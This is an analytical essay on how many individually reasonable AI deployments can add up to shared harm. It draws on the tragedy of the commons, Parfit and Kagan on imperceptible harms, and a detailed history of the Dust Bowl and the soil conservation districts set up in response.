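# Governing harms that build up from many individually reasonable AI deployments

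## How reasonable choices add up to a shared harm

Firms, public offices and private individuals now use artificial intelligence (AI) for a great deal of ordinary work, mostly with good reason. If there are enough of these uses, some may still damage something everyone depends on. An early example comes from unemployment insurance in the United States, where officials began to confirm claimants' identity with ID.me, a face-matching service. The software failed to recognise a man named Bill Baine. Thomas and Bartolo report in *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (2022) that the app then offered him a virtual appointment with a waiting time of 2 hours and 47 minutes, which did not change for weeks. He went without benefits for months. In the three weeks after officials introduced ID.me, the number of people drawing benefits fell by 40%. Some of those who dropped out were presumably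 fraudsters, but it is unclear how many were in Baine's position.

Baine's lost months are a harm to one claimant. Thomas and Bartolo also count harms spread across the public, including the hours people spend on hold and a loss of trust in public services that is hard to repair. One office that automates its front desk adds very little to either, but many offices, banks and insurers doing the same could add a lot.

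A cumulative harm is one that many separate acts produce together, though each is acceptable or nearly harmless on its own. Here the acts are deployments, in which a firm, institution or person (the deployer) puts an AI system to regular use for some purpose.

Cumulative harm can build up from individually reasonable choices, without the fault that starts an accident, the malicious intent behind misuse, or the datable event in which one or more AI systems suddenly seize control. *Systemic Risks*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, describes how companies, countries and individuals might each choose sensibly, with systems that work exactly as designed, and together reshape society in ways that nobody intended. The chapter compares this to the financial crisis of 2008, which no single bank caused. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that exclusion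 or market distortion often results from the interaction between models, data practices, incentives and users' habits, none of which need be a problem in isolation. The argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how often such harms occur. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has extended the idea to existential risk, under the name of accumulative risk.

Accidents and cumulative harms overlap. Baine's trouble started with a fault, perhaps a poor internet connection, and a small accident can contribute to a cumulative harm when it recurs in thousands of offices.

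### The common pasture

An externality is a harm or benefit to people other than the person making the decision. Factory smoke is the usual example, and the law scholar Nathalie Smuha, whose work Thomas and Bartolo draw on, compares AI to it. Each release of waste from a refinery may do little harm, but the releases build up over years, and a neighbour who develops asthma can seldom trace the illness to any one release.

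Many externalities operate through a shared stock, a quantity that many people depend on and that use can deplete, such as topsoil, fish, antibiotics that still work, or the hours expert reviewers can spare. Economists call such a stock open access when nobody can be kept from drawing on it.

In 1832 William Forster Lloyd, a political economist at Oxford, asked, "Why are the cattle on a common so puny and stunted?" Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons* summarizes his answer. Once a pasture carries as many animals as it can feed, a herdsman who adds one more keeps the whole gain, while all the herdsmen share the loss of grass. Because his gain is larger than his share of the loss, he adds the animal, and so do the others. Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, made this argument famous and applied it to population growth. He allows that an open pasture can serve its users well for centuries,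 as long as war, poaching and disease keep the herds below what the land can carry. The trouble starts when those checks disappear. He argues that better technology would not solve the problem and that people need "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon".

The argument depends on open access and the absence of any agreed limit. H. Scott Gordon had already modelled the same logic for fisheries. Elinor Ostrom later documented commons whose users kept overuse in check, so common ownership alone does not make overuse inevitable. The argument also applies to people who are not selfish. Parfit (1984) points out in *Reasons and Persons* that the result is usually the same if each person acts for his family or for those he loves. A clinic that automates its letters for the sake of its patients can be in the same position as the herdsman.

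A threshold is a level of the stock beyond which damage grows sharply or becomes hard to reverse. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines a village that lives off a small lake. Taking one extra fish doesn't affect whether the fish population can replace itself, but if several dozen villagers each take one more, the population crashes. Feedback delay is the time between the acts that cause a harm and when people see it.

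### A gain for each and a loss for all

Suppose 1,000 deployers face the herdsman's choice, and each can adopt an AI system. Each adoption brings the adopter a gain of 10 and imposes a loss of 0.02 on each of the 1,000, including the adopter. The units could be thousands of pounds or hours of work.

A deployer that counts only its own gain of 10 and its own cost of 0.02 expects to come out 9.98 ahead by adopting. But its adoption costs each of the 1,000 deployers 0.02, or 20 in total, and 19.98 of that falls on the others. If all 1,000 adopt, each gains 10 but bears a total cost of 20, which leaves it 10 worse off than if nobody had adopted.

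| Number who adopt | Position of each adopter | Position of each non-adopter | Total for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +9.98 | −0.02 | −10 |
| 500 | 0 | −10 | −5,000 |
| 1,000 | −10 | – | −10,000 |

Each adoption brings a gain of 10 and a loss of 20, so the group is worse off from the first one. But until half the group has adopted, every adopter is still better off than at the start and would say so in a survey. Once the other 999 have adopted, the remaining deployer ends up at −19.98 if it abstains and −10 if it adopts. Adopting leaves a deployer 9.98 better off than abstaining, whatever the others do.

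Fuller information alone would therefore not change the outcome, because every deployer in the example could know the whole table and still adopt. Parfit divides the possible solutions into political and psychological ones. Political solutions make the harmful choice impossible, or attach a reward or penalty so that the better choice is also in each person's own interest. Psychological solutions change people's motives, so that they become trustworthy enough to keep a joint promise, reluctant to free-ride on others, unwilling to do what they could not will everyone to do, or more concerned for everyone else. He thinks these moral solutions are often the best, partly because nobody has to enforce them. Political solutions also face a similar problem to the one they are meant to solve, because getting a rule passed takes work that benefits everyone, and in a large group each person is tempted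 to leave that work to others.

### What delay does

In that example the cost arrives at once. In many real cases it comes through a stock that fills slowly. Suppose that deployments add 10 units a year to some harmful stock, for instance wrong entries in reference works that everybody consults, and that corrections clear 5% of the stock each year. Starting from zero, the stock S follows

S(t+1) = 0.95 S(t) + 10.

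Suppose serious damage begins when S passes 100, no one notices it for five years, and all inflow stops as soon as someone does.

| Year | Stock | What is happening |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | No serious damage |
| 10 | 80 | No serious damage |
| 13 | 97 | Last year below the threshold |
| 14 | 102 | Threshold crossed, nobody notices |
| 19 | 125 | Damage noticed, all inflow stops |
| 23 | 101 | Still above the threshold |
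| 24 | 96 | Below it again |

Nobody did anything new in year 14, and the inflow was the same 10 units as in every earlier year, so anyone looking for the decision that caused the damage would not find one. The stock then stayed above the threshold for ten yearly readings, even though the response in year 19 was the strongest possible. If people had noticed at once and stopped the inflow in year 14, the stock would have been back under 100 a year later.

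A milder response shows the effect of the delay more clearly. Suppose that in year 19 the deployers only halve the inflow, to 5 units a year. The stock then sinks towards 100 but never falls below it, because at that level corrections remove 5 units a year, as many as come in. The same halving in year 0 would have kept the stock under the threshold for good. These results depend on numbers chosen for illustration. With faster clearance, say 20% a year, an inflow of 10 would never lift the stock above 50, and there would be no crisis. One of the first steps in assessing any supposed cumulative harm is therefore to find out how quickly the stock renews or clears.

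### Five ways in which acts combine

When harms simply add up, each act does the same damage however many came before it, so reducing the number of acts reduces the harm proportionally. With the 1,000 deployers, for example, the last adoption causes the group a loss of 20, just as the first did.

Other harms occur only when a threshold is crossed. The villagers at Kagan's lake can take extra fish for a while without affecting next year's stock, until the population is too small to recover. A small cut in the catch may therefore make no difference, but it may prevent the collapse if it comes just before the threshold is reached.

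Congestion arises when people want the same limited capacity at the same moment. In Parfit's example, everyone in a suburb may go to work by car or by bus. Each driver saves himself some time but delays a hundred others by twenty seconds each, or a thousand others by two seconds each. Either way, the delays add up to 2,000 seconds, a little over half an hour, though each is so small that nobody would complain to him. If every user delays every other by the same amount, the total delay grows roughly with the square of the number of users, so doubling the traffic about quadruples the delay. Congestion clears when the load drops, unlike the collapse of a fish population, which may persist after fishing stops.

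Correlated failure concerns when errors happen. Suppose that 1,000 deployers each rely on a system that fails on one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, about ten systems fail on a typical day, and more than 30 fail on fewer than one day in a million. If all 1,000 deployers instead use the same model, which fails for all of them together, the average is still ten failures a day, but every system fails on the same one day in a hundred. A deployer who tests its own system finds a 1% failure rate in either case.

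With imitation, an act matters mainly because others copy it or feel they have to keep up. CeSIA says that companies that do not automate risk becoming uncompetitive, and that each round of adoption makes the next one harder to refuse. If each adoption leads on average to 0.8 further adoptions, a single decision eventually results in five adoptions, including the first (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on). In the first worked example, the decision's total harm to the group would then be 100 instead of 20. The strength of this effect will vary a good deal. Kagan remarks that a person's example to others is often significant and may be decisive, while Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, thinks that for many of us the chance of swaying enough people to alter the harm is tiny. A large hospital or a ministry that publicly adopts a system presumably sways more people than a shopper does.

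Real cases mix these forms. Imitation can spread one model through a whole trade, for example, until its errors strike everywhere at once.

### Can an act that nobody notices be wrong?

A deployer who accepts all of this can still reply that, whatever deployers do together, its own system made no perceptible difference. Philosophers have debated this reply for more than forty years, and the debate bears on whether a duty can fall on a single deployer or only on the group.

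Parfit holds that an act can be wrong because of its effects on other people, even if none of them could ever notice those effects. His example is the best-known case for this view. In what he calls the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers have one victim each, and each turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn noticeably changes the victim's pain, but after a thousand turns the pain is severe. The torturers then reorganise, so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand victims' machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, and although no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse, it would be absurd to conclude that the torture has become innocent.

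It is harder to say why each torturer acts wrongly, and Parfit offers two explanations. The first is that pain may get worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer adds a little to the pain of a thousand people and inflicts a great deal in total. The second is that each act is wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. To separate the two, Parfit imagines a day when only one torturer comes to work. The victims are already in about as much pain, from natural causes, as five hundred turns would give them, and the torturer presses his button once. Parfit is inclined to think that this man acts wrongly, but he knows many people who disagree, so he prefers the second explanation, which appeals to what groups do. Vance (2025), who defends the same approach, notes that Parfit returned to it in an unpublished 1988 piece about what he called harmless polluters.

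The appeal to groups does not explain why an act that makes no difference to a harm belongs to the set of acts that cause it. Nefsky raises this problem in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* and reports that Parfit later conceded that the principles with which he had tried to define the group leave out the acts he wanted to condemn. Some philosophers reply that a person who holds back, or helps, expresses solidarity with those at risk. Nefsky (2023) objects in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* that, on this view, holding up a banner would do as well as giving thirsty people water.

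Kagan instead denies that individual acts make no difference. His example is a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases change nothing, because the butcher reorders only after selling about 25 birds. But each purchase has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so its expected effect is one chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered a replacement after every sale. More generally, if one act in 1,000 triggers a harm of 1,000 units, the expected harm of each act is 1 unit, and a person who gains less than that from it should refrain.

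Kagan's algebra connects this with the sums above. Suppose n acts bring a total good g, spread evenly, and one of them, nobody knows which, triggers a total harm B. The expected value of each act is then (g − B)/n, which is negative whenever the whole practice does more harm than good. With the 1,000 deployers, g is 10,000 and B is 20,000, so each adoption has an expected value of −10, the same net loss to the group as when the harms simply added up. As long as nobody knows where the threshold lies, a single great harm warrants the same restraint as a thousand small ones. Parfit had made a related point about tiny risks. If engineers ignored a one-in-a-million chance of disaster in each of the many components of many reactors, they would soon have run that risk a million times.

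The calculation fails for someone who knows where the threshold lies, as Kagan acknowledges. If a shopper learns for certain that 66 other chickens will sell that day, his own makes 67, the butcher reorders two crates either way, and the expected harm is zero. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that the appeal to expected consequences fails in more cases than this one. According to the blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), part of the reasoning is that knowing about the buffers in a supply chain can make a person more confident that the threshold is far away than the average alone suggests.

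Suppose 1,000 deployers contribute equally to the inflow of the slowly filling stock. By year 14 each has added about 0.1 to a stock of 102.5. Without any single deployer, the stock would still reach 102.4 and cross the threshold of 100 in the same year. If only the year of crossing matters, each deployer's share changed nothing, but if the damage grows with every unit above 100, each share adds to it. So part of what looks like a moral dispute depends on how the damage changes with the stock, which someone could measure.

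That leaves harms like the torturers', where there seems to be no threshold. Kagan argues that such cases cannot exist. With no switches on, the victim says he is in no pain. If no single switch ever changed how he felt, he would say the same after each one, up to the thousandth, when he is plainly in agony. So at least one switch must make a difference he can feel. On this view, every case of collective harm has triggers, and the calculation of expected harm applies to all of them.

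Nefsky replied in the same journal that year that this argument does not establish its conclusion. There may be no sharp boundary between a fish population that can renew itself and one that cannot, and in that case no particular fish triggers the collapse. A tiny change in something that causes harm, such as an electric current, also need not change the harm. Kagan's defenders answer that a tipping point can exist even if it is unknowable and depends on luck. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, finds that Nefsky exposed serious shortcomings in the argument without refuting its conclusion, and that the leading theories of vagueness do imply a threshold in every such case. But the threshold may be imperceptible, and if only perceptible differences matter morally, crossing it need not do any harm that counts. Nye, writing on ecological footprints, maintains that reasoning from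 expected consequences can handle outcomes that are neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless.

Nefsky's second objection holds even if every act carries some small risk. *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* describes Ms. Lavish, who drives her large car along a scenic road most Sundays for fun, and Ms. Green, who lives frugally and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. Suppose a trip by either woman produces the same emissions and the same pleasure. Either the expected harm of such a trip is too small to outweigh the pleasure, and Lavish does nothing wrong all year, or it is large enough, and Green's rare outing is wrong too. Both conclusions are hard to accept. Nefsky calls for an "imperfect" view, which, like what philosophers call an imperfect duty, leaves some latitude about when to act on it. Her 2023 paper also suggests that an act can help to bring about an outcome even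 if the outcome would have been the same without it.

Judging from this debate, the expected-cost argument is a good guide when the threshold is unknown and the harm comes in steps, but a doubtful one otherwise. The participants disagree about what each person owes, but none doubts that the thousand torturers together inflict severe pain, or that the villagers together empty the lake. A rule that binds everyone can be justified by the joint harm, without deciding whether any single deployer is guilty.

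### Benefits accumulate too

The same reasoning applies to good effects. Parfit describes a thousand wounded men suffering from thirst in a desert, and a thousand people who can each pour a pint of water into a cart. The men will share the water equally. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little for him to notice, but all the pints together relieve his pain. A person who keeps his pint back because he thinks it would make no difference reasons just as the harmless torturer does. Once the cart is full, though, nobody has a reason to add another pint, because the water would only overflow.

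Suppose 1,000 deployers use the same database, and each can pay 10 for a correction that is worth 0.02 to every one of them. A deployer that pays alone is 9.98 worse off, but if all pay, each is 10 better off. An outsider who saw only that nobody paid for corrections might conclude that they were worthless.

Accumulating costs therefore do not prove harm on their own. If each deployer in the first example gained 30 from adoption instead of 10, the costs would still add up to 20 for each, but everyone would end up 10 better off. If the gains differ between deployers, an adoption raises the combined total when it is worth more than 20 to the adopter and lowers it when it is worth less. A regulator who measured only the costs could not tell which adoptions raise the total and which lower it.

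## The Dust Bowl: erosion that spread from farm to farm, and the districts set up to stop it

The Dust Bowl was a decade of drought, crop failure and dust storms on the Great Plains, the dry grassland that runs from Montana and the Dakotas to Texas. The drought began in the north in 1930, spread south and lasted until 1940. The worst storms struck the area where Kansas, Colorado, Oklahoma, Texas and New Mexico meet. By 1938, according to the federal Soil Conservation Service, ten million acres of the southern plains had lost their top five inches of soil.

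Unlike the grass on Lloyd's common pasture, most soil on the Plains had an owner. Many owners did not look after their soil, even though a farmer who let his field blow away lost his own land. One reason was that what happened to a field depended on the fields upwind of it.

### From ploughed grass to moving sand

Grass had held the soil in place until farmers ploughed it up, for reasons that made sense at the time. Wheat prices rose during the First World War, and the government urged farmers to grow more. When prices fell in the early 1920s, many planted extra wheat to make up the lost income. Tractors sped up the work, and the weather was mostly favourable. Uekötter (2015), in *The Meaning of Moving Sand*, reports that wheat acreage on the Southern Plains tripled between 1925 and 1931. Some of the new fields belonged to "suitcase farmers", investors from elsewhere who sowed a crop and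 returned only for the harvest. The farmers who lived there had no long-term weather records to consult, and most had known only a few good years.

Farmers on the Plains sow wheat in autumn and cut it in summer, which leaves the ground without cover for long periods. Repeated ploughing had also broken the soil into powder. Moist soil forms clods that the wind cannot easily lift, but in the drought the clods dried out and the wheat failed, leaving little to protect the soil from the wind.

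In *Small Farms, Externalities, and the Dust Bowl of the 1930s*, the economists Hansen and Libecap (2003) distinguish three ways wind moves soil.

| Movement | Size of the grains | Share of the soil moved | Where the soil goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Under 0.1 mm | 3–40% | High into the air, sometimes for hundreds of miles |
| Saltation | 0.1–0.5 mm | 50–80% | In hops across nearby fields |
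| Creep | 0.5–1 mm | 7–25% | Along the ground |

Suspension made the black clouds in the famous photographs and carried off the most fertile part of the soil. Dust that blew 500 miles from Texas to Iowa held ten times as much organic matter and nine times as much nitrogen as the soil it left behind. The farmer whose field was eroding bore much of that loss. The dust could enrich the land where it settled, but it also made people and livestock ill.

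Neighbours suffered more from the heavier grains, which piled up in drifts as high as 40 feet and smothered crops. As the grains moved, they also broke the crust and killed the plants on the next field, so its soil began to blow too. The Farm Security Administration, a federal agency that helped poor farmers, said in 1937 that "one man cannot stop the dust from blowing but one man can start it." Writers on erosion have compared the process to an epidemic or an avalanche, which people have to stop at its source.

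Farmers could limit wind erosion by dividing a field into bands laid across the wind, sowing wheat in some and leaving the others fallow (unplanted for a season) with the stubble of the last crop still standing. Stubble a foot high shelters about 20 feet of very sandy soil downwind of it, and more than 300 feet of heavy clay loam. Fallow land also stores moisture for the next crop. Belts of trees sheltered the soil too, but trees would not grow in many parts of the Plains.

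Fallow strips fail when the wind already carries sand. If the field upwind was bare, its sand filled the stubble, buried the first strip and moved on to the second. A farmer who followed official advice left a third to a half of his crop area fallow each year, and a neglectful neighbour could make that sacrifice worthless. Each bare field damaged nearby land and also reduced what the neighbours could gain by taking care, which made the next bare field more likely.

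### Farms too small for the problem

To control erosion fully, farmers had to protect all the cultivated land in an area with similar soil and terrain. Hansen and Libecap put the size of such an area at 50,000 to 500,000 acres or more. The Homestead Act, under which the government gave away much of the Plains, had limited claims to between 160 and 320 acres. Even the smallest area could therefore hold more than 150 homesteads, and the largest about 3,000.

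Even if farms had been merged to the size that suited wheat growing, each would have been much smaller than an erosion area. Agricultural economists in the 1930s thought that a farm of about 1,280 acres could produce efficiently and that a larger one would gain little more. With farms of that size, even the smallest erosion area would have had about 40 owners. In 1935, about 70% of farms in the main cropping counties were below 500 acres.

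Small farms also made erosion worse because much of the benefit of leaving their land fallow went to neighbours. Suppose a farmer who leaves a strip fallow gives up wheat worth 10 and prevents damage worth 16 on the land downwind. On a small farm, half of that land belongs to someone else, so the farmer would gain only 8 and sows wheat instead. The owner of a larger farm that keeps three-quarters of the benefit gains 12 and leaves the strip fallow. But if sand from a careless neighbour halves the strip's effect, the larger farmer would gain only 6 and sows wheat too. Hansen and Libecap use a formal model to predict the same two effects: small farms leave less land fallow, and they discourage fallow on the large farms around them.

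Poverty was another reason farmers planted all their land. A family on 160 acres with a mortgage might not get through the year if it left a third of the land unplanted.

### Testing the explanation

A federal survey of 263 North Dakota farms in 1936 gives some direct evidence. Farms of 240 acres or less had 9% of their cropland fallow, while those above 2,050 acres had 22%. The rise was uneven, since farms of 241 to 400 acres had 15% and those of 721 to 880 acres only 11%. Every group left less fallow than the third to a half of cropland that officials recommended. Careless neighbours may have discouraged even the large farmers, but the shortfall could also mean that large farmers thought the official advice excessive.

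Hansen and Libecap ran a broader test using the agricultural censuses from 1930 to 1964. For Plains counties where crops covered at least 40% of the farmland, they related the fallow share of cropland to the average farm size and the spread of farm sizes. In 1935, fallow was more common where farms were larger and less common where small and large farms were mixed together. The fallow share was 14% at that year's average farm size of 512 acres. The estimated share rises more and more slowly with farm size and peaks at 1,526 acres, where it is 36%, about what officials wanted.

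There are reasons to be cautious about the second figure. An average of 1,526 acres is about four standard deviations above the mean for these counties, so hardly any county had an average that high in 1935. The same method applied to the 1930 census gives a peak share of only 17%. The census also counted idle land as fallow, and from 1933 the government was paying farmers to plant less in order to raise prices. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because counties with larger farms had more fallow in every census year.

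Hansen and Libecap then used maps from 1934 to grade wind erosion in 285 counties from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). They estimated how the grade varied with the share of farmland under cultivation, allowing for rainfall, wind speed and the sandiness of the soil.

| Share of farmland cultivated | Predicted chance of severe erosion | Predicted chance of no erosion |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 66% (the average) | 0.26 | 0.10 |
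| 100% | 0.58 | 0.02 |

A very small homestead might well have had all its land under cultivation, but for a whole county that would have been extreme. Also, neither analysis directly measures how much of the erosion came from small farms. One links farm size to fallow, and the other links cultivation to erosion.

The historian Geoff Cunfer puts more weight on the weather, and notes that the broad pattern of land use on the Plains has changed little since. Without the drought there would have been no Dust Bowl. But counties that had ploughed more of their land fared worse even after allowing for rainfall, so cultivation mattered too. The evidence that farm size explains how much land was ploughed is decent but less direct.

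### What people knew and when

A drought before the 1930s had already given warning of the danger. It produced a small dust bowl in Thomas County, Kansas, where storms swept over 65,000 acres between 1912 and 1914, and Kansas State College issued its first bulletin on controlling wind erosion in 1912. Then the rain returned, the First World War drove up wheat prices, and farmers kept ploughing. Between 1924 and 1929 they converted another 15 million acres of grass to wheat. A farmer who had read the bulletin still bore the cost of leaving land fallow, while part of the benefit went to others.

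Erosion by water was easier to miss. Phelps's *A Vision of the New Deal Unfulfilled* (2006) describes how rain removed soil in thin, even layers that farmers hardly noticed. When small gullies formed between the rows, the farmer's next ploughing filled them in and hid the damage.

Hugh Hammond Bennett, a soil scientist at the US Department of Agriculture, spent years trying to draw attention to soil loss. He co-authored the 1928 bulletin *Soil Erosion: A National Menace*, wrote for popular magazines and lectured across the country. He calculated that water removed at least three billion tons of soil a year from US fields and pastures, enough to fill a freight train that would circle the equator 37 times. He also pressed for research stations, whose staff eventually recorded more than 300,000 observations of soil and water loss under different crops.

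In 1934 Bennett's new agency, the Soil Erosion Service, surveyed the whole country. Its staff judged that wind had damaged 65% of the Great Plains, 15% of it severely. Phelps credits these findings and the dust storms with finally winning the public's attention. In the spring of 1935 Bennett was arguing for a permanent agency before a Senate committee when dust from the Plains reached Washington. Helms (1990), in *Conserving the Plains*, recounts that the senators went to the windows to watch the sky darken, though he thinks the bill would probably have passed anyway. Congress created the Soil Conservation Service that April.

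Bennett was the country's best-known expert on erosion, but he was slow to recognize its most famous case. He came from North Carolina and thought of erosion mainly as the work of water. According to Uekötter, Bennett's 1933 erosion map left out the Dust Bowl region. In February 1934 the Secretary of the Interior had to draw his attention to soil blowing away in the Dakotas. In June Bennett was still warning that heavy rain might damage the Southern Plains, where people were longing for rain.

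The survey also came too late to serve as an early warning. Officials had no reliable earlier figures on the extent of erosion, so they had no good baseline for the 1934 maps. The survey did record which counties had suffered and how badly. That record was enough to justify spending money, and economists still rely on it.

### From demonstration farms to districts

At first the government tried to persuade farmers by example. From 1933 Bennett's agency signed five-year agreements with farmers in selected areas. The farmers promised to use methods that protected the soil, and the agency supplied advice, seed, equipment and labour. Neighbours were supposed to see the results and adopt the same methods.

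Few did. Hansen and Libecap found, in records from 1936 and 1937 for areas in Colorado, Kansas, New Mexico and Texas, that farmers who cooperated had 25% of their cultivated land in fallow or protective strips, against 14% for those who did not. Since farmers chose whether to join, these figures do not show how much the projects changed behaviour. In Dalhart, Texas, the cooperating farms averaged 629 acres and the others 418, so the projects may have attracted the farmers with most to gain from them. Philip Glick, a government lawyer, recalled that visitors admired the terraces and then asked where they would find the money for such equipment. The government could not afford the same treatment for every farm in the country.

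M. L. Wilson, the Assistant Secretary of Agriculture, wanted local bodies to take over erosion control because he did not believe that officials in Washington could manage it on millions of farms. Government lawyers doubted that the courts would let Congress create such bodies itself, so Glick helped to draft a model law for the states to pass. President Franklin Roosevelt sent it to their governors in February 1937. According to histories published by the Soil Conservation Service, Arkansas passed the first state law on 3 March that year. In August, seven years after the drought began, a district in North Carolina, far from the Plains, became the first to sign an agreement with the Department of Agriculture.

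A soil conservation district is a local public body that farmers set up by vote to coordinate erosion control. The Soil Conservation Service's *A Standard State Soil Conservation Districts Law* opens with a finding that improper land use was causing increasingly serious erosion. It also states that an occupier who fails to control erosion sends soil and water onto other people's land and can make conservation there difficult or impossible. The neighbour's buried strips are an example of this.

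Under the law, everyone who farmed land in a proposed district, tenants as well as owners, could vote on whether to create it. Once it existed, the district could lend machinery, carry out conservation work and draw up plans. Individual farmers could sign five-year contracts under which the Soil Conservation Service provided staff, seed and fencing.

The district could also regulate, but its supervisors first had to publish a proposed rule and put it to a second vote. If a majority of the votes supported it, the supervisors had to reconsider whether the district needed it. They could then ask a court for permission to enter the land of a farmer who broke the rule, do the work themselves and charge him the cost plus 5%. Officials said they intended this only for "key lands", the fields without which the whole effort would fail. A separate board could grant exemptions for hardship.

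Districts in Kansas ranged from about 250,000 to nearly 600,000 acres in 1941, which matched the scale of the problem. But most districts nationwide followed county boundaries, even though wind and water cross them.

The federal government also used farm payments to reduce wind erosion. From 1938, the agency that paid farmers to limit their crops required those on the Plains to use effective methods against it. A farmer had to earn 30% of his payment through conservation, and lost a dollar for each acre on which he did not apply approved methods. If officials judged that his land had become a hazard to surrounding farms, he received nothing from the 1939 conservation programme, which paid $162 per applicant.

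Farmers with more land seem to have been keener on the districts than those with less. In Fallon County, Montana, the farmers who petitioned for a district had 2,889 acres on average, nearly twice the county's mean of 1,511. In two other Montana counties the difference was much smaller.

### Powers that districts hardly used

Hansen and Libecap treat the power to compel farmers as a central part of the remedy. They argue that thousands of small farmers with little reason to cooperate could not have reached an agreement quickly by bargaining, so a public body had to be able to force them as well as pay them. This argument follows from their theory, and the model law did contain the necessary powers, but Phelps found that districts almost never used them.

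Twenty-seven states passed a version of the law in the first year, and all had by 1947. By 1969 there were more than 3,000 districts, covering 99% of the country's farms and ranches. But only 33 states let districts regulate land use, and some of those did so reluctantly. Until 1942 the Soil Conservation Service gave more money to states with stronger laws, so legislatures had a reason to grant the power whether or not they wanted districts to use it. Kansas, Oklahoma, Texas and Kentucky required 90% approval before a regulation could take effect, and the first three were at or near the centre of the Dust Bowl.

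By 1967 only a few districts in three states had adopted regulations. The North Dakota district issued grazing permits, and the Oregon district made owners control drifting sand. Colorado went furthest, with at least 13 districts passing ordinances by 1945, including restrictions on ploughing up grassland. The state legislature then cancelled all ordinances except those that 75% of the affected landowners reapproved within 45 days. Eight districts renewed theirs but seldom enforced them.

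The most successful of the Colorado ordinances dealt with land that was already blowing, and in 1951 the legislature in effect extended that rule to the whole state. Districts met less resistance when they based their rules on physical measurements of the erosion hazard than when they relied on the supervisors' opinion.

Phelps gives several reasons for the general reluctance. Farmers ran the districts and wanted help for their own land more than rules about it. Requests for help used up the available money and staff, and supervisors did not like to punish a farmer who was still waiting for assistance. They also disliked taking their neighbours to court, and many regarded compulsion as "un-American". In his essay *The Land Ethic*, published posthumously in 1949, the conservationist Aldo Leopold complained that farmers had adopted the methods that paid them anyway and ignored those that mainly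 benefited the community.

The Soil Conservation Service also moved away from compulsion. In 1934 Bennett had suggested that federal money should go only to states that forced all landowners to cooperate, and in 1935 he praised Mussolini's land reclamation programme to Congress. Uekötter describes how the agency later settled into giving advice, which one long-serving employee compared to selling insurance. By 1952 Bennett's successor associated compulsion with Stalin.

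This record is strong evidence against the idea that district regulations held the soil in place, but other kinds of pressure may have helped. Kansas, Oklahoma and Texas had passed separate laws in 1935 that let officials enter private land and fine owners, and a court in Haskell County, Kansas, gave farmers the right to work a neighbour's field to stop it blowing. Farmers who neglected their land also risked losing federal payments, which came with conditions that required no vote or lawsuit to enforce. Some farmers may also have cooperated because they knew the district could act against them, but the 90% rule must have made that threat weak in the states that suffered most. Anyone who wants to copy the districts for AI would have to decide whether to copy the advice and money, which farmers accepted, or the regulatory power, which went mostly unused.

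### The drought of the 1950s

Drought came back in the 1950s, and by one standard index it was worse on the southern plains in 1956 than in 1934 (Coppess 2019, *The Conservation Question, Part 3*). Most specialists still agree that the erosion was far less damaging than in the 1930s.

Wind erosion was still serious in the 1950s, and the area exposed to it was larger than in the 1930s. After watching a great dust storm in February 1954, H. H. Finnell, a leading authority on wind erosion, wrote that the damage to land had already exceeded that of the 1930s. But most of the old Dust Bowl now lay outside the worst areas, which included land that farmers had ploughed during and after the Second World War, although much of it was unsuitable for crops. Parts of the old Dust Bowl joined the worst areas only after three more years of drought. Conservation work in the 1930s had concentrated on the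 old Dust Bowl, so the shift suggests that the work helped, though differences in the drought's severity may explain part of it.

By the mid-1950s, funding and machinery had improved. The Department of Agriculture spent $13.3 million in 1954 and another $9.3 million in 1955 on emergency tillage, which brings moist soil to the surface so that it resists the wind. Helms points out that powerful tractors let farmers do this in time. Many farmers had also learned to cut weeds with blades that pass just under the surface and leave the stubble standing. Farmers were less poor, too, and Finnell observed that they were abandoning their farms much more slowly than in the 1930s, which presumably left fewer fields untended.

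Farms also grew in the counties that Hansen and Libecap studied, from an average of 557 acres in 1930 to 968 in 1964, while the fallow share of cropland rose from 5% to 24%. Their estimates for the whole period imply that this growth alone would have raised the fallow share by about 7 of those 19 percentage points, and their estimates for 1935 imply about 13. Larger farms might therefore account for between a third and 70% of the increase, and the rest could have come from subsidies, advice, districts, prices or new methods.

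Coppess gives most of the credit for ending the Dust Bowl to the return of the rain. Among human changes, he thinks irrigation did the most to prevent another one. After the Second World War, farmers adapted surplus engines to pump water from the Ogallala aquifer, which lies under the western Plains. Withdrawals quintupled between 1949 and 1974. The drought of the 1950s came early in that expansion, so irrigation may better explain why there was no second Dust Bowl in later decades than why there was none in the 1950s. The aquifer refills so slowly that its water is effectively non-renewable, and its level has dropped a long way. If Coppess is right, farmers protected the soil partly by depleting another shared resource.

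Government purchases of damaged land probably contributed less. Federal agencies bought about 11 million acres to return to grass, but less than half of the land they acquired on the southern plains between 1938 and 1941 had been cropland.

Nobody can neatly separate these explanations, because the changes happened together. Coppess cites research that found serious wind erosion had fallen by 65% to 70% by 1937. The first districts were only just forming then, so they cannot have caused the early improvement. Their later effect is harder to judge. Powder River County in Montana did not organise its district until December 1953, so for some years farmers with and without districts faced similar weather. Comparing them would come closer to isolating the districts' effect. Hansen and Libecap instead compare one decade with another, and almost everything about farming on the Plains changed between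 those decades.

The best-supported explanation is a combination of larger farms, public money and better methods, with the districts mainly delivering the money and advice. The federal government reached a similar conclusion at the time. Its Great Plains Conservation Program of 1956 was voluntary, and offered farmers contracts of up to ten years that paid part of the cost of changing their land use.

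### Lasting costs and new seeds

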